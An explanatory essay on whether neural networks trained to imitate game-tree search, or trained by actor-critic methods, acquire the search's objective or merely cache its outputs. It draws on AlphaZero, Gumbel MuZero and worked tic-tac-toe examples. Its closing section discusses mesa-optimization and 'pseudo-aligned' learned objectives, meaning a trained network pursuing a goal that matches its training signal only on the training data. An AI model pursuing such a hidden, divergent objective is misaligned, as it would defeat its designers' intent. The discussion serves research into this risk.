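# Do Policies Distilled from Search Inherit the Objective of the Search?

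## What would it mean for a network to inherit the objective of a search?

Many of the strongest programs for chess, Go and similar games combine a neural network with a search. In one quick pass, the network turns a position into a probability for each legal move. The search is slower because it follows possible continuations several moves deep and compares the positions they lead to. In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by using each part to improve the other. The network guides the search and learns to reproduce the search's output. This training is called distillation because one pass through the network replaces a much longer computation.

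The search works toward an objective its programmers wrote down, a good score at the end of the game. It is less clear what objective, if any, the trained network has. It may weigh moves by how likely they are to win, and would still do so in positions unlike any in its training. Or it may hold a large, well-organised store of good moves and have no representation of winning. Strong play in ordinary games is consistent with both. The same question applies to actor-critic methods, in which a network learns to act under the guidance of a learned estimate of future reward. Answering it requires knowing fairly exactly what these networks learn from.

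### Policies, values and a small position

A policy is a function that maps a situation to a probability for each available action. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) defines the value of a state as the average reward from following a given policy from there on. The Q-value of an action is the expected reward from taking that action and then following the policy. In a board game the only reward usually comes at the end, say +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so a value is a forecast of the result.

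Take this position in tic-tac-toe, with X to move:

```
X | X | .
O | O | .
. | . | .
```

The top-right square wins immediately. The middle-right square blocks O's row, and correct play then leads to a draw. Any of the three bottom squares loses, because O completes the middle row. With perfect play afterwards, the Q-values are +1 for the winning square, 0 for the blocking square and −1 for each losing square. The value of the position depends on who is playing. It is +1 for a perfect player and −0.4 for someone who picks one of the five squares at random and then plays perfectly.

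### One turn of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly tries out lines of play and spends more tries on moves that look good. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes the version that AlphaZero took over from its Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. For every move in its tree, the search stores a visit count N (the tries so far), a prior P (the probability the network gave the move before any searching) and an average result Q. Each try has three steps.

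First comes selection. Starting from the current position, the search follows at each point the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + N),

where c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The second part of the sum is a bonus. It favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as a move collects tries, so that in the long run Q decides. Next comes expansion: on reaching a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it and runs the network on it once, which yields priors for the moves there and a value estimate v. If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the score instead. Finally the search backs the result up, raising the visit count of every move along the path by one and folding the new result into each average. When the tries run out, the program plays a move according to the visit counts, either the most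 visited one or a random draw weighted by visits.

Suppose that a barely trained network gives the blocking square a prior of 0.5, the winning square 0.2 and each losing square 0.1. Let c be 1, let the value estimate be 0 for every unfinished position, and let the priors be equal deeper in the tree. Before the first try, every bonus is zero because no move has any visits. Suppose the search breaks the tie by choosing the move with the highest prior. It tries the block, which returns 0. The second try also goes to the block, whose bonus is now 0.25, compared with 0.2 for the winning square. By the third try, the winning square has the larger bonus (0.28 against 0.24), so the search tries it, the game ends, and the rules return +1. From then on, the winning square has a Q of 1 and gets almost every try. After 50 tries it has 47 visits, the block has 3 and the losing squares have none, which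 gives visit shares of 94%, 6% and 0%. The network gave the wrong move the highest prior, but most visits still went to the winning move because the search reached a finished game.

### The training loop

AlphaZero starts from random parameters and plays against itself, with a fresh search for each move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 800 tries per search during training and generated 44 million games of chess. They added random noise to the priors at the root so that neglected moves would sometimes get a hearing. For each position the program saves the visit shares, written π, and, once the game is over, the result z from the point of view of the player who was to move. The network has two outputs, a policy head that gives move probabilities p and a value head that gives a prediction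 v of the result. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term penalises errors in the value head's prediction of the result. The middle term, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the policy head's probabilities equal the visit shares. The last term penalises large parameters to discourage overfitting (its c is unrelated to the constant in the search). The improved network then guides the searches in the next games, those searches produce better visit shares, and the cycle repeats.

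In the tic-tac-toe position, with the priors above and an eventual win for X, the value term is (1 − 0)² = 1 and the policy term is about 1.55. Training pushes v toward 1 and moves probability from the blocking square to the winning square. The policy term reaches its minimum, about 0.23, when the policy head reproduces the visit shares exactly.

Anthony and colleagues independently developed the same loop for the connection game Hex and named it expert iteration. A slow expert, typically a tree search, finds good moves in a sample of positions. A fast apprentice, typically a neural network, learns to imitate those moves and so generalises to positions the expert never saw. The apprentice then guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to imitate in the next round. Anthony and colleagues assign discovery to the expert and generalisation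 to the apprentice. This division complicates the question of inheritance, because the expert compares outcomes, while the apprentice learns the moves that result.

### Where the objective gets in

The score of a finished game enters this system at two points. The search uses it directly when a line of play reaches the end of the game and the rules return +1, 0 or −1. When the search stops earlier, it uses an estimate from the value head, which learns from z. The objective is itself a design choice. AlphaGo Zero estimates and maximises the probability of winning, while AlphaZero, as Silver and colleagues note, uses the expected outcome because chess and shogi have draws. In both cases, a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

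The policy head's term in the loss contains no z. If X, choosing at random by visit share, had drawn the blocking square in that game, then blundered and lost, the value term would push v down toward −1 instead of up toward 1. The policy term would still be 1.55 and would push toward the winning square just as hard. If the programmers reversed the rules, so that completing a line loses, the formula for the policy term would stay the same. Only the visit shares fed into it would change, because the search would now return −1 from the top-right square. Winning therefore affects the policy head only indirectly, through the visit shares produced by a search that favors winning moves. Grill and colleagues (2020) proved in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that these shares approximate a definite trade-off between high Q-values and closeness to the prior, so they do carry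 information about value, though the proof doesn't establish whether the network extracts it.

The game's outcome can also influence the policy indirectly, because both heads share the same stack of layers and errors in predicting z change those layers. Silver and colleagues found that merging the two networks of earlier AlphaGo versions into one made move prediction slightly less accurate but the program much stronger. They attributed the improvement partly to more efficient computation, but mainly to a common representation that serves both purposes. The policy head can therefore draw on a representation related to the outcome, though the loss doesn't require it to. The original Hex apprentice lacked even this indirect route, since it had no value output and learned only from the expert's moves.

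### Actor and critic

An actor-critic method also trains a policy against an evaluator, but it does not give the policy a finished answer to copy. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network, or a second output, that estimates the return, which is the total reward from a given point onward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the field's goal as choosing a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the pairing of actor and critic to a pole-balancing system that Barto and colleagues built in 1983.

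After each action the method compares what happened with what the critic predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The actor's parameters then change in proportion to δ, making the action more probable if δ is positive and less probable if it is negative. On average δ estimates the advantage, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines as how much better or worse an action is than the policy's expected return in that state. The critic learns by regression, fitting its predictions either to observed returns or to targets built from its own later estimates.

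Suppose the critic values the tic-tac-toe position at 0.3 for X, with no discounting. If the actor takes the winning square, δ is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 and that move becomes more likely. If it blocks, and the critic values the new position at 0, δ is −0.3 and the block becomes less likely, even though a draw itself carries no penalty. The reward therefore acts on the actor more directly than z acts on AlphaZero's policy head. But the actor never has to output or predict the critic's estimate, which is used only to set the size and direction of the actor's updates. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

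### Four things that "inheriting the objective" might mean

The simplest alternative to inheriting the objective is caching the search's output, which means learning to reproduce what the search chose without evaluating anything at the moment of choice. A lookup table is the clearest example. It might list "top right 94%, middle right 6%" for our position, and it would play well without containing anything about winning. A cache can also contain general rules. The rule "if two of your marks and an empty square share a line, fill the square" covers many positions at once but still involves no comparison of outcomes. In so small a game the distinction is slight, since filling the line is the same as winning. It matters more when a good pattern comes ten moves before the result it leads to. The claim that a network has inherited the objective, rather than cached the output, can mean at least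 four things.

In the weakest sense, *same behaviour*, the policy picks what the search would pick in familiar positions. A high rate of agreement on positions from the sort of games used in training is evidence for this. Frequent disagreement on those positions is evidence against it, especially where the search found a large difference between moves, though swapping one winning move for another hardly counts. The lookup table passes this test perfectly, so passing shows that the distillation worked but very little about what the network contains.

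*Value in the outputs* is a stronger claim. It holds that the policy's probabilities reveal how good the search estimated each move to be, including the moves it did not choose. Shares of 94, 6 and 0 do look like a ranking of win, draw and loss. The claim gains support if someone can recover the search's Q-values, or at least their order, from the probabilities alone across many positions. It is weakened if moves with similar probabilities turn out to have very different Q-values. In the worked example, the bottom squares ended with no visits because their low priors kept the search from ever trying them. A second winning move among them would also have ended with none, so a share of zero doesn't show that a move is bad. A table that stores the full visit shares would pass this recovery test too.

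*Value inside* is a claim about the network's internal activity rather than its outputs. It is the claim that this activity contains an estimate of the outcome. Researchers look for the estimate with a probe, a small model that they train to read a quantity off the activity. If a probe predicts results on new positions better than an equally simple model that sees only the board, that is evidence for the claim. Repeated failure of reasonable probes is evidence against it, though not decisive, since the estimate may be in a form the probes cannot read. The claim is false of a pure table, which has no such estimate. It is close to true by construction for a network with a value head, because the value head has to get its prediction from the shared layers. The claim is informative for a network that learned from moves alone, or for an actor that shares nothing with its critic.

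The strongest claim is *value in use*, which means that the estimate causes the choice of move, including in unfamiliar positions. A network can contain an estimate without using it to choose a move. A single number for the whole position also cannot by itself select a move, since it is the same for all five squares. The network would need something that differs between the moves, such as an estimate of where each one leads, or a way for the overall estimate to shift its style of play, for instance toward safety when ahead.

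Two kinds of experiment can help show whether a network has inherited the search's objective. In the first, a researcher edits the network's internal estimate of an outcome and checks whether its move changes. For example, if the top-right square is made to register as a loss, the policy should switch to the block if it was using the estimate, and play the same move if it was not. The second experiment withholds a type of situation from training. Suppose the training games never included a position in which both players have an open pair, like the one in our example. Such a position would trigger both habits in a network that had one for completing lines and another for blocking them, and training would not have taught it which comes first. A network that compares outcomes would take the win. Because a single correct answer could be luck, the test needs many such positions.

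*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network's policy and value heads can disagree. The researchers trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where they could check the network's output in every legal position. The program learned to play optimally, yet in many positions the policy head favored a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The value head's output is therefore unlikely to have produced those moves. The researchers trace the mismatch to the loss function, which has a term for each head but none for their agreement, and they show that search hides it during play. To measure it, they built a second policy from the value head alone, by looking one move ahead, and computed how far the two policies diverge. They cut the divergence by up to 76% by sometimes having the program choose its moves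 with the second policy during training, and by training it further on positions where the value head was inconsistent. The policy might still depend on a value estimate, because the policy head could draw on a better one in the shared layers. But the presence of a value head and a strong policy in the same network is not evidence that the value head drives the policy.

### Pursuing the wrong thing, or judging it badly

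Suppose the trained network plays the blocking square in our position and the game is drawn. At least three different networks would make that move, so the move alone doesn't show that the network failed to inherit the objective of winning. One might have the wrong objective, such as prolonging the game. It correctly identifies the top-right square as a win but avoids it because winning would end the game. Another might have the right objective but poor judgement. It selects moves by their chance of winning but estimates that chance badly for the top-right square, perhaps because such positions were rare in training. A third might block out of habit, without comparing moves, so its move reflects neither a wrong objective nor faulty judgement.

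A value head can misjudge positions even when it is trained on the correct score. It learns from how self-play games ended, which is not always how they would have ended with best play. If X picks moves by the visit shares above, it blocks 6% of the time and draws, so the average result the value head is trained on for this won position is 0.94. Early in training, when play is weaker, the average could be far lower. Grupen and colleagues studied value heads that had been trained on the correct score throughout. They found the largest errors in positions that training had visited rarely or never, including confident predictions of a loss where the true result was a win.

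Testing the network on varied positions can distinguish these cases, but replaying the same position cannot. A network that favours long games should consistently pass over quick wins, and should choose the slower of two wins or two losses. Errors of judgement should instead cluster in kinds of positions that training covered poorly, and should show no consistent bias. Probing the network's internal representations also helps. If a probe finds that the top-right square is represented as winning, but the network blocks instead, this rules out simple misjudgement. The network then has either a wrong objective or an estimate that does not affect its choice of move. Turning the search back on would not distinguish the cases, because the search scores finished games by the rules and would find the top-right square whichever of the three networks guided it.

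## What does a search-derived target say beyond the chosen move?

The visit shares used as the policy head's target depend on how the search rated the alternatives to the chosen move. This dependence can be written as a formula and, in principle, reversed to recover the ratings. A target that named only the chosen move could teach the network to copy the search's play but not how the search rated the alternatives, and the claim of *value in the outputs* would then have little support.

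### What visit shares approximate

The search's selection rule adds to each move's Q the bonus c · P · √N / (1 + n), where N now counts all tries from the position so far and n the move's own. Grill and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, rewrote the bonus in terms of shares. Let y(a) be the share of move a, after crediting each of the m legal moves with one extra visit so that no share is zero. The bonus then equals λ · prior(a) / y(a), where

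λ = c · √N / (m + N).

So the search always tries the move with the highest q(a) + λ · prior(a) / y(a).

The same score turns up in an optimisation problem. Take the policy y that maximises

qᵀy − λ · KL(prior, y).

The term qᵀy is the average Q-value of a player who picks moves with probabilities y. KL(prior, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over moves of prior(a) · log(prior(a) / y(a)). It is zero when y equals the prior, and it grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any move the prior allowed. Adding a little probability to move a raises the expression at the rate q(a) + λ · prior(a) / y(a), which is the search's score for that move. The search therefore picks the move where one more visit improves the expression fastest. Grill and colleagues also proved that the search never selects a move whose share of visits already exceeds its probability in the exact solution.

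At the maximum, the rates must be equal for all moves, because otherwise shifting probability from a low-rate move to a high-rate one would still help. Call the common rate α. Solving for y gives

y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − q(a)),

where α takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe this as the policy that forces every move's selection score to be equal. In an ordinary search the scores only creep toward each other as the tries accumulate.

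The approximation is decent even for the 50-try search in tic-tac-toe. With the search's final Q-values, the formula gives 90% to the winning square, 6% to the block and a little over 1% to each losing square. The visit shares, counting the extra visit per move, are 87%, 7% and 2%. Grill and colleagues show that if the exact solution stayed fixed during the search, every visit share would end up within (m − 1) / (m + N) of it. λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so quadrupling the tries about halves it. The visit shares therefore stay near the prior in a short search and depend more on the Q-values as the search gets longer.

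### Reading the values back out

Rearranging the formula gives the difference in value between any two moves:

q(a) − q(b) = λ · [prior(b) / target(b) − prior(a) / target(a)].

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and Q-values of 0, 0.5 and 0.2, and let λ be 0.1. Then α is about 0.535, and the formula gives the target. The last two columns show what someone would infer from that target, first using the true priors and then assuming all three priors were equal.

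| Move | Prior | Q-value | Target | Inferred gap to A, true priors | Inferred gap to A, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.112 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.858 | +0.50 | +0.26 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.030 | +0.20 | −0.82 |

Using the true priors recovers the gaps in value between the moves exactly. Assuming equal priors makes C look like the worst move by a wide margin, although it is better than A. C's target probability is small because its prior was small. The ratio of target probability to prior shows that C is better, since it is 30% for C and only 19% for A.

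The target is thus a correction to an earlier policy, and it gives the values of moves only when combined with that policy. A researcher who has saved the earlier network and the search settings can recover those values by subtraction. But training moves the network's output from the earlier policy toward the target, and nothing in the loss requires the network to preserve the earlier policy separately. The trained network's probabilities alone do not determine how the moves it disfavours rank by value, let alone how far apart their values are.

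Whole-number visit counts also create a practical difficulty, because rounding distorts the smallest shares most, and those shares hold the information about inferior moves. With three moves and c = 1, a λ of 0.1 corresponds to about 94 tries, and C's share amounts to three visits, including the extra one. If C had received one visit fewer, its inferred lead over A would drop from about 0.2 to 0.04.

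### What repeated training does to the ranking

AlphaZero repeats this correction many times, using the network's new output as the next prior. If the process converges, the target equals the prior. For any move with positive probability, the formula then reduces to α − q(a) = λ, so all such moves have the same Q-value. A fully converged policy therefore gives every inferior move probability zero, and its probabilities no longer show which inferior moves are worse than others. The probabilities of the moves it still plays don't reflect their quality either. If two moves both win and the prior splits them 90 to 10, the search keeps that split, and the difference between them reflects the history of training.

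The probabilities do come to match the ranking on the way there. If the Q-values and λ of the worked example stay fixed and the network copies each target perfectly, A's probability soon falls about sixfold per round and C's about fourfold, so C overtakes A in the fifth round. By then C has a probability of about 0.00012 and A about 0.00009. The order is now right, but both probabilities are so small that a search of 94 tries, or even 800, would round them to zero.

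Real systems do not reach this limit because their searches are finite. λ stays above zero, so each round moves the policy only part of the way, and the Q-values shift as the value head learns. Frankston and Howard illustrate the effect of finite search with two slot machines that pay +1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and −1 otherwise. Starting from equal priors, the search never stops visiting the worse machine, whose share of visits falls only in proportion to 1/√N. With c = 1, the formula still gives it about 8% of the visits after 200 tries.

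The noise that AlphaZero adds to the priors has a larger effect. In *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Seify and Buro (2020) adapt the method to a tile-matching puzzle and give the mixture as three quarters of the network's prior plus one quarter of a random probability vector. Suppose the policy has converged on B and the noise falls evenly on the three moves. The search then starts from priors of 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083, and the target is about 0.014, 0.964 and 0.022. C gets more weight than A because its Q-value is higher. Noise intended for exploration can therefore preserve a slight ranking of the inferior moves. It also makes any single target harder to decode, because it usually falls unevenly and inverting the formula requires knowing the particular noise that the search drew.

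Training on old data makes the targets even harder to interpret. Grill and colleagues trained their agents from buffers that each held the last 500,000 steps of play, and a faster variant of expert iteration by Anthony and colleagues trains on every dataset collected so far. A network that learns from such a mixture fits an average of targets made with different priors and different Q-values, so no single prior can be used to recover Q-values from that average.

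### Does the extra information help the network play?

Anthony and colleagues tested this on a 9×9 Hex board. Their expert at this stage was plain MCTS with 10,000 tries per move and no guiding network. They used 100,000 of its decisions to train one network to predict the chosen move and another to reproduce the visit shares. The two predicted the expert's choice almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7% respectively. Yet the visit-share network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo, an expected score of about 57% in games between them. Both networks played their most probable move in these games, so the difference did not come from one playing more randomly.

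Their explanation is that visit shares make the training cost-sensitive. Suppose the search split its visits 51 to 49 between two moves in one position and 95 to 5 in another. Compare a network that puts 90% on the more-visited move with one that puts 90% on the other move. Under the chosen-move loss, favoring the less-visited move raises the loss by 2.2 in both positions. Under the visit-share loss, it raises the loss by 0.04 in the close position and 2.0 in the lopsided one. A network that cannot get every position right therefore has a lower visit-share loss if it makes its errors where the search split its visits almost evenly. This fits the result well, since the visit-share network made slightly more errors, but those errors were presumably less serious.

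Errors here are weighted by visit counts, which reflect value only as far as the prior allows. Visit counts are easier to interpret when this Hex expert searches without a network, because the search starts by treating all moves alike. Assuming equal priors is then roughly right, although the expert also pooled statistics about moves across the tree. Once the apprentice network begins to guide the search, its move probabilities also affect each move's share of visits. Anthony and colleagues give another reason to use graded targets at that point, which is that later searches rely on the network's ratings of moves the current expert never plays. But a gain of 50 Elo in one comparison doesn't show that the network recovered the Q-values, because making errors where they matter less would be enough to produce that gain.

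Training a network on a search's choices worked better than training it on the search's values in four of seven Atari games, which suggests that values in the target are not what matters most. Guo, Singh and colleagues made this comparison in 2014 in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. They ran a slow search on 800 complete games of each and trained one network to predict the search's value for every action, and another to predict only which action it chose. The network trained on choices scored 5,342 against 2,405 in Beam Rider, 2,273 against 1,024 in Seaquest and 672 against 441 in Space Invaders, and it also scored higher in Breakout. The network trained on values did better in Q*bert, by 12,755 to 11,574. The two tied in Pong and nearly tied in Enduro.

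In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a richer target did not produce a better player. They offer no firm explanation and say the result needs checking on more games. A plausible explanation is that much of the training on raw values goes into fitting the overall level of the score, which is the same for every action, and the network gets the small differences that decide the choice wrong. Seify and Buro simplified the target by discarding the visit counts and training only on the move with the highest value found in each position. They could do this because a puzzle has no opponent, so a sequence of moves that scored well in the search will score just as well when played. In a two-player game, a move with a high value and few visits may have a refutation that the search hasn't found.

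### Targets built directly from Q-values

Visit shares only approximate the solution of the optimisation problem, so Grill and colleagues proposed computing the solution from the search's Q-values and using it as the target. If the search finds a strong move late, the move's Q-value rises at once, but its visit share takes many more tries to reflect the move's strength. They tested the change on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with a reduced version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of the game. At 5 tries per decision, changing the target accounted for most of the improvement. At 50 tries it made no noticeable difference, as expected if the visit shares were by then close to the exact solution.

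Frankston and Howard use the exact solution at every position in the tree as well as for the training target. Their search distributes its tries according to the prior alone, ignoring results, so it can evaluate positions in large batches. In their training runs, it produced networks of the same quality in about a third of the time. Unlike AlphaZero's visit counts, the visit counts in this search contain no information about value, so all the value information in the target comes through the formula.

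*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more widely used alternative. They started from the fact that AlphaZero can train its network toward a worse policy when it has few tries. They illustrate the problem with a simpler rule, which tries only the most probable moves and plays the best of them. Suppose three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q-values of 0, 0 and 1. With two tries, the rule examines only the first two moves and plays one of them, so it scores 0. Drawing a move from the prior would score 0.2 on average.

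Their programs, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, sample a set of moves at random, favouring those with high priors, and then eliminate half of the remaining moves in each of several rounds. Visit counts from such a search mostly record the round in which a move dropped out, so the target uses Q-values:

target(a) ∝ prior(a) · exp(σ(q(a))),

where σ is an increasing function. A move that the search did not visit has no Q-value of its own, and Danihelka and colleagues fill the gap with an estimate of the policy's average value. The move then has zero advantage, meaning that the target treats it as neither better nor worse than average. This removes one defect of visit shares, where an unvisited winning move and an unvisited blunder both get zero. The stand-in is still no measurement. If the search in the worked example visits only A and B, their average weighted by the priors is about 0.17,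 and C gets roughly that value whatever it is really worth.

The new target still depends fully on the prior, so to compare two moves, a reader has to divide each move's target probability by its prior probability and take the difference of the logarithms. The fixed point is also the same, since the target equals the prior only when all moves with positive probability have equal Q-values. The exponential sharply lowers the probability of worse moves. In the setting that Danihelka and colleagues used for Go, σ multiplies the Q-value by 50 plus the visit count of the most visited move, so with equal priors, a move that is worse by 0.1 ends up at least 148 times less probable. In principle the target still contains the values of poor moves, but at probabilities so low that training does almost nothing to correct errors in them. Frankston and Howard suspect that exponential formulas like this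 one, which also appear in many actor-critic methods, lower the probabilities of the least favoured moves too much.

Gumbel MuZero works very well as a training method. On 9×9 Go, it learned reliably with 2 tries per move, while MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer. How much the graded target contributes is less clear, because Danihelka and colleagues also trained on only the move the search selected and concluded that this was enough for many applications. Versions of the method remain in use. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes the Q-based target for a puzzle game, and *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) adopts the same construction for tasks with continuous actions.

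The most recent change to the target comes from Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026). In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, they keep the exponential form but shrink each move's advantage according to the uncertainty of its Q-value, which falls as the search visits the move more often. They also argue that giving every unvisited move the same value discards what the network could have predicted about each one, so they add a network output that predicts a Q-value for every move. On 9×9 Go, the new target alone raised playing strength by 108 Elo over Gumbel AlphaZero. Adding the output increased the lead to 277 Elo, whereas Gumbel AlphaZero became weaker with the same output.

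Values are harder to read from a policy trained on this target than from one trained on the earlier ones, because each move's probability now combines the prior, the estimated value and the confidence in that estimate. If uncertainty cuts the weight of a barely tested move to a quarter, its apparent advantage of 0.4 gets the same boost as a well-tested move's advantage of 0.1. Repeating the update still erases the grading among weaker moves. Oren and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions in which the evaluation errors die away, the total probability of all suboptimal moves goes to zero.

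A program can also do without a policy target. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a network only to estimate the value of positions, and chose moves by comparing its estimates for the positions one move ahead. On Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where perfect solvers give the true values, the network's estimates were more accurate than those of their AlphaZero, and its play was competitive with much less computation. In this design the estimated outcome determines the move by construction, which is not guaranteed for a policy head trained on visit shares or on their Q-based replacements.

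### What no policy target contains

None of these probability targets contains the value of the position. If every Q-value in the worked example dropped by 0.9, to −0.9, −0.4 and −0.7, α would also drop by 0.9 and the target would not change. An even game and a nearly lost one can therefore produce identical targets. Choosing a move requires only the differences between Q-values. Boige and colleagues make the corresponding point about value estimates, which still pick the best move if they are all wrong by the same amount. Guo and colleagues' regression target did contain the position's value, as does AlphaZero's value target. MuZero's probability targets also omit the scale of the values, because the search rescales its Q-values so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. Doubling every reward in the game would leave these targets unchanged.

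The target also leaves out why a move is good. Frankston and Howard describe a small one-player game in which going left ends the game with a score of 1, while going right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. After about 1,000 tries, their search values the right branch at 1.98 and gives it a target of 98.4%. The target would be the same if going right ended the game with a score of 1.98. It doesn't show that the move is good only if the player also makes the correct second choice, or that a mistake there lowers the score by 5 points. A network may learn the correct second choice from the target for the next position, but neither target shows the link between the two decisions.

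Finally, the target does not identify the objective the search was using. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and can earn a large reward by bringing six divers to the surface, but earns nothing for bringing up fewer. Guo and colleagues' search looked at most 300 steps ahead, which was too few to reach that reward, so its choices did not favour rescuing divers. The network was trained on those choices and not on the game's rewards. It learned to line up with enemies and shoot them, and it also ignored the divers. The network's training data would have been the same if the search had placed no value on rescuing divers. Targets from many different positions can narrow down the search's objective, but only where the candidate objectives favour different moves within the number of steps the search looks ahead.

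## Is there reason to expect a network that imitates search to aim at anything?

Since the targets don't identify an objective, a policy that aims at winning would have acquired that aim only because the aim helped it predict what the search would choose. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce such a policy. They have argued mostly from general considerations about neural networks, in one long paper and in posts and comments on AI safety forums.

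### The argument from compression

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard argument that a trained network could have an objective of its own. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on what it computes, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"). Training scores networks on the base objective, while a mesa-optimizer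 scores its own options on its mesa-objective.

A good chess or Go policy must give a sensible answer in a vast number of positions. Listing the answers position by position would take an enormously long program, but the rule "work out where each move leads and take the one that leads somewhere best" is short and covers every position. Training favours simple functions, partly through explicit penalties, such as the one on large parameters in AlphaZero's loss, and partly through a tendency that networks show even without penalties. It should therefore lean toward the short rule, which contains a search and an objective for that search. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a single long maze. The list of turns that solves it may be longer than a general path-finding program, so a learner with a strong enough bias toward short programs could learn to solve every maze after training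 on one.

They add an argument from variety, with a toy model. Optimization power comes in bits, and each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Bits spent on tuning responses in advance get divided among the N kinds, while a search inside the network can apply all its power to the situation at hand. If it costs training f(x) bits to build a network that can apply x bits of its own, each situation receives

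(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this largest. Hubinger and colleagues leave f open. With P = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x², the results are as follows.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits per situation from tuning | Total with inner search | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
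| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

A network's own search hardly affects its performance when there are ten kinds of situation, but accounts for all of it when there are a thousand. Tic-tac-toe is closer to the first case, because a few rules are enough to play it perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that, given reasonable limits on computation, a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could play chess well only by learning something like a tree search.

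The model's N and x are both easy to overestimate for board games. Nearly every game of chess reaches new positions, but few of them require a completely different policy, so N is far smaller than the number of positions. The network's own contribution, x, is limited by how much computation the network can do, as acknowledged in a footnote to the paper. If the network could contribute 3 bits, enough to pick the best of eight options, and there were a thousand kinds of situation, each kind would receive about 13 bits, 10 of them from tuning.

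### When programmers have already written the search

AlphaZero as a whole is an optimizer by this definition. That doesn't make it a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote its search. The open question is whether the network inside it is one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a hand-written search might reduce the benefit of a learned one, because it leaves less optimization for the network to do. Forum commenters have made the same point about AlphaGo.

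faul sname (2023), in *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, describes the original AlphaGo's policy network as an "adaptation executor", which matches patterns while a value network and a search weigh outcomes. It puzzled faul sname that adding such a component made the program stronger. The least exotic explanation in the post is cost. On a 19×19 board, rating every legal move with the value network could take 361 runs, whereas the policy network rates them all in one. A network with that job needs to propose plausible moves quickly, and has no obvious use for an objective.

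This is a good account of how a search uses its network, but AlphaZero's policy loss doesn't account for what the search could find on its own. If the search finds a sacrifice that pays off ten moves later and the network missed it, the loss penalises the miss in full. Giving the search more tries can also make the target harder to predict from patterns alone. The hand-written search therefore leaves the pressure toward an inner search in place, and may add to it. However, a program that calls its network hundreds of times a turn needs a fast network, so engineers choose one with less room for a search of its own.

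A second complication is that the policy head's base objective is to match the visit shares, so a mesa-optimizer that arose there could score moves by anything that predicts those shares. In the Seaquest experiment by Guo and colleagues, a network that sought only the rewards within 300 steps would have predicted the search's choices very well, and would have inherited a short-sighted version of the game's objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *pseudo-aligned* for a mesa-objective that agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere. Their example is an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, which may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Even if the compression argument is right, it implies only that the network will have some objective, which need not be the one the programmers gave the search.

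### Short programs and fast programs

The most direct reply is *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022). Vendrov grants that a search is often the shortest program for a task, but denies that training favours short programs. A short program can take a long time to run. Shuffling a list at random until it is in order, for example, is about the shortest sorting program there is, but it is far too slow to use. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, works within a computation budget that the designers have already fixed. Vendrov imagines a budget of 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Within such a budget, computation used to examine bad moves cannot be used to recognise good ones, and a shorter program has little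 or no advantage.

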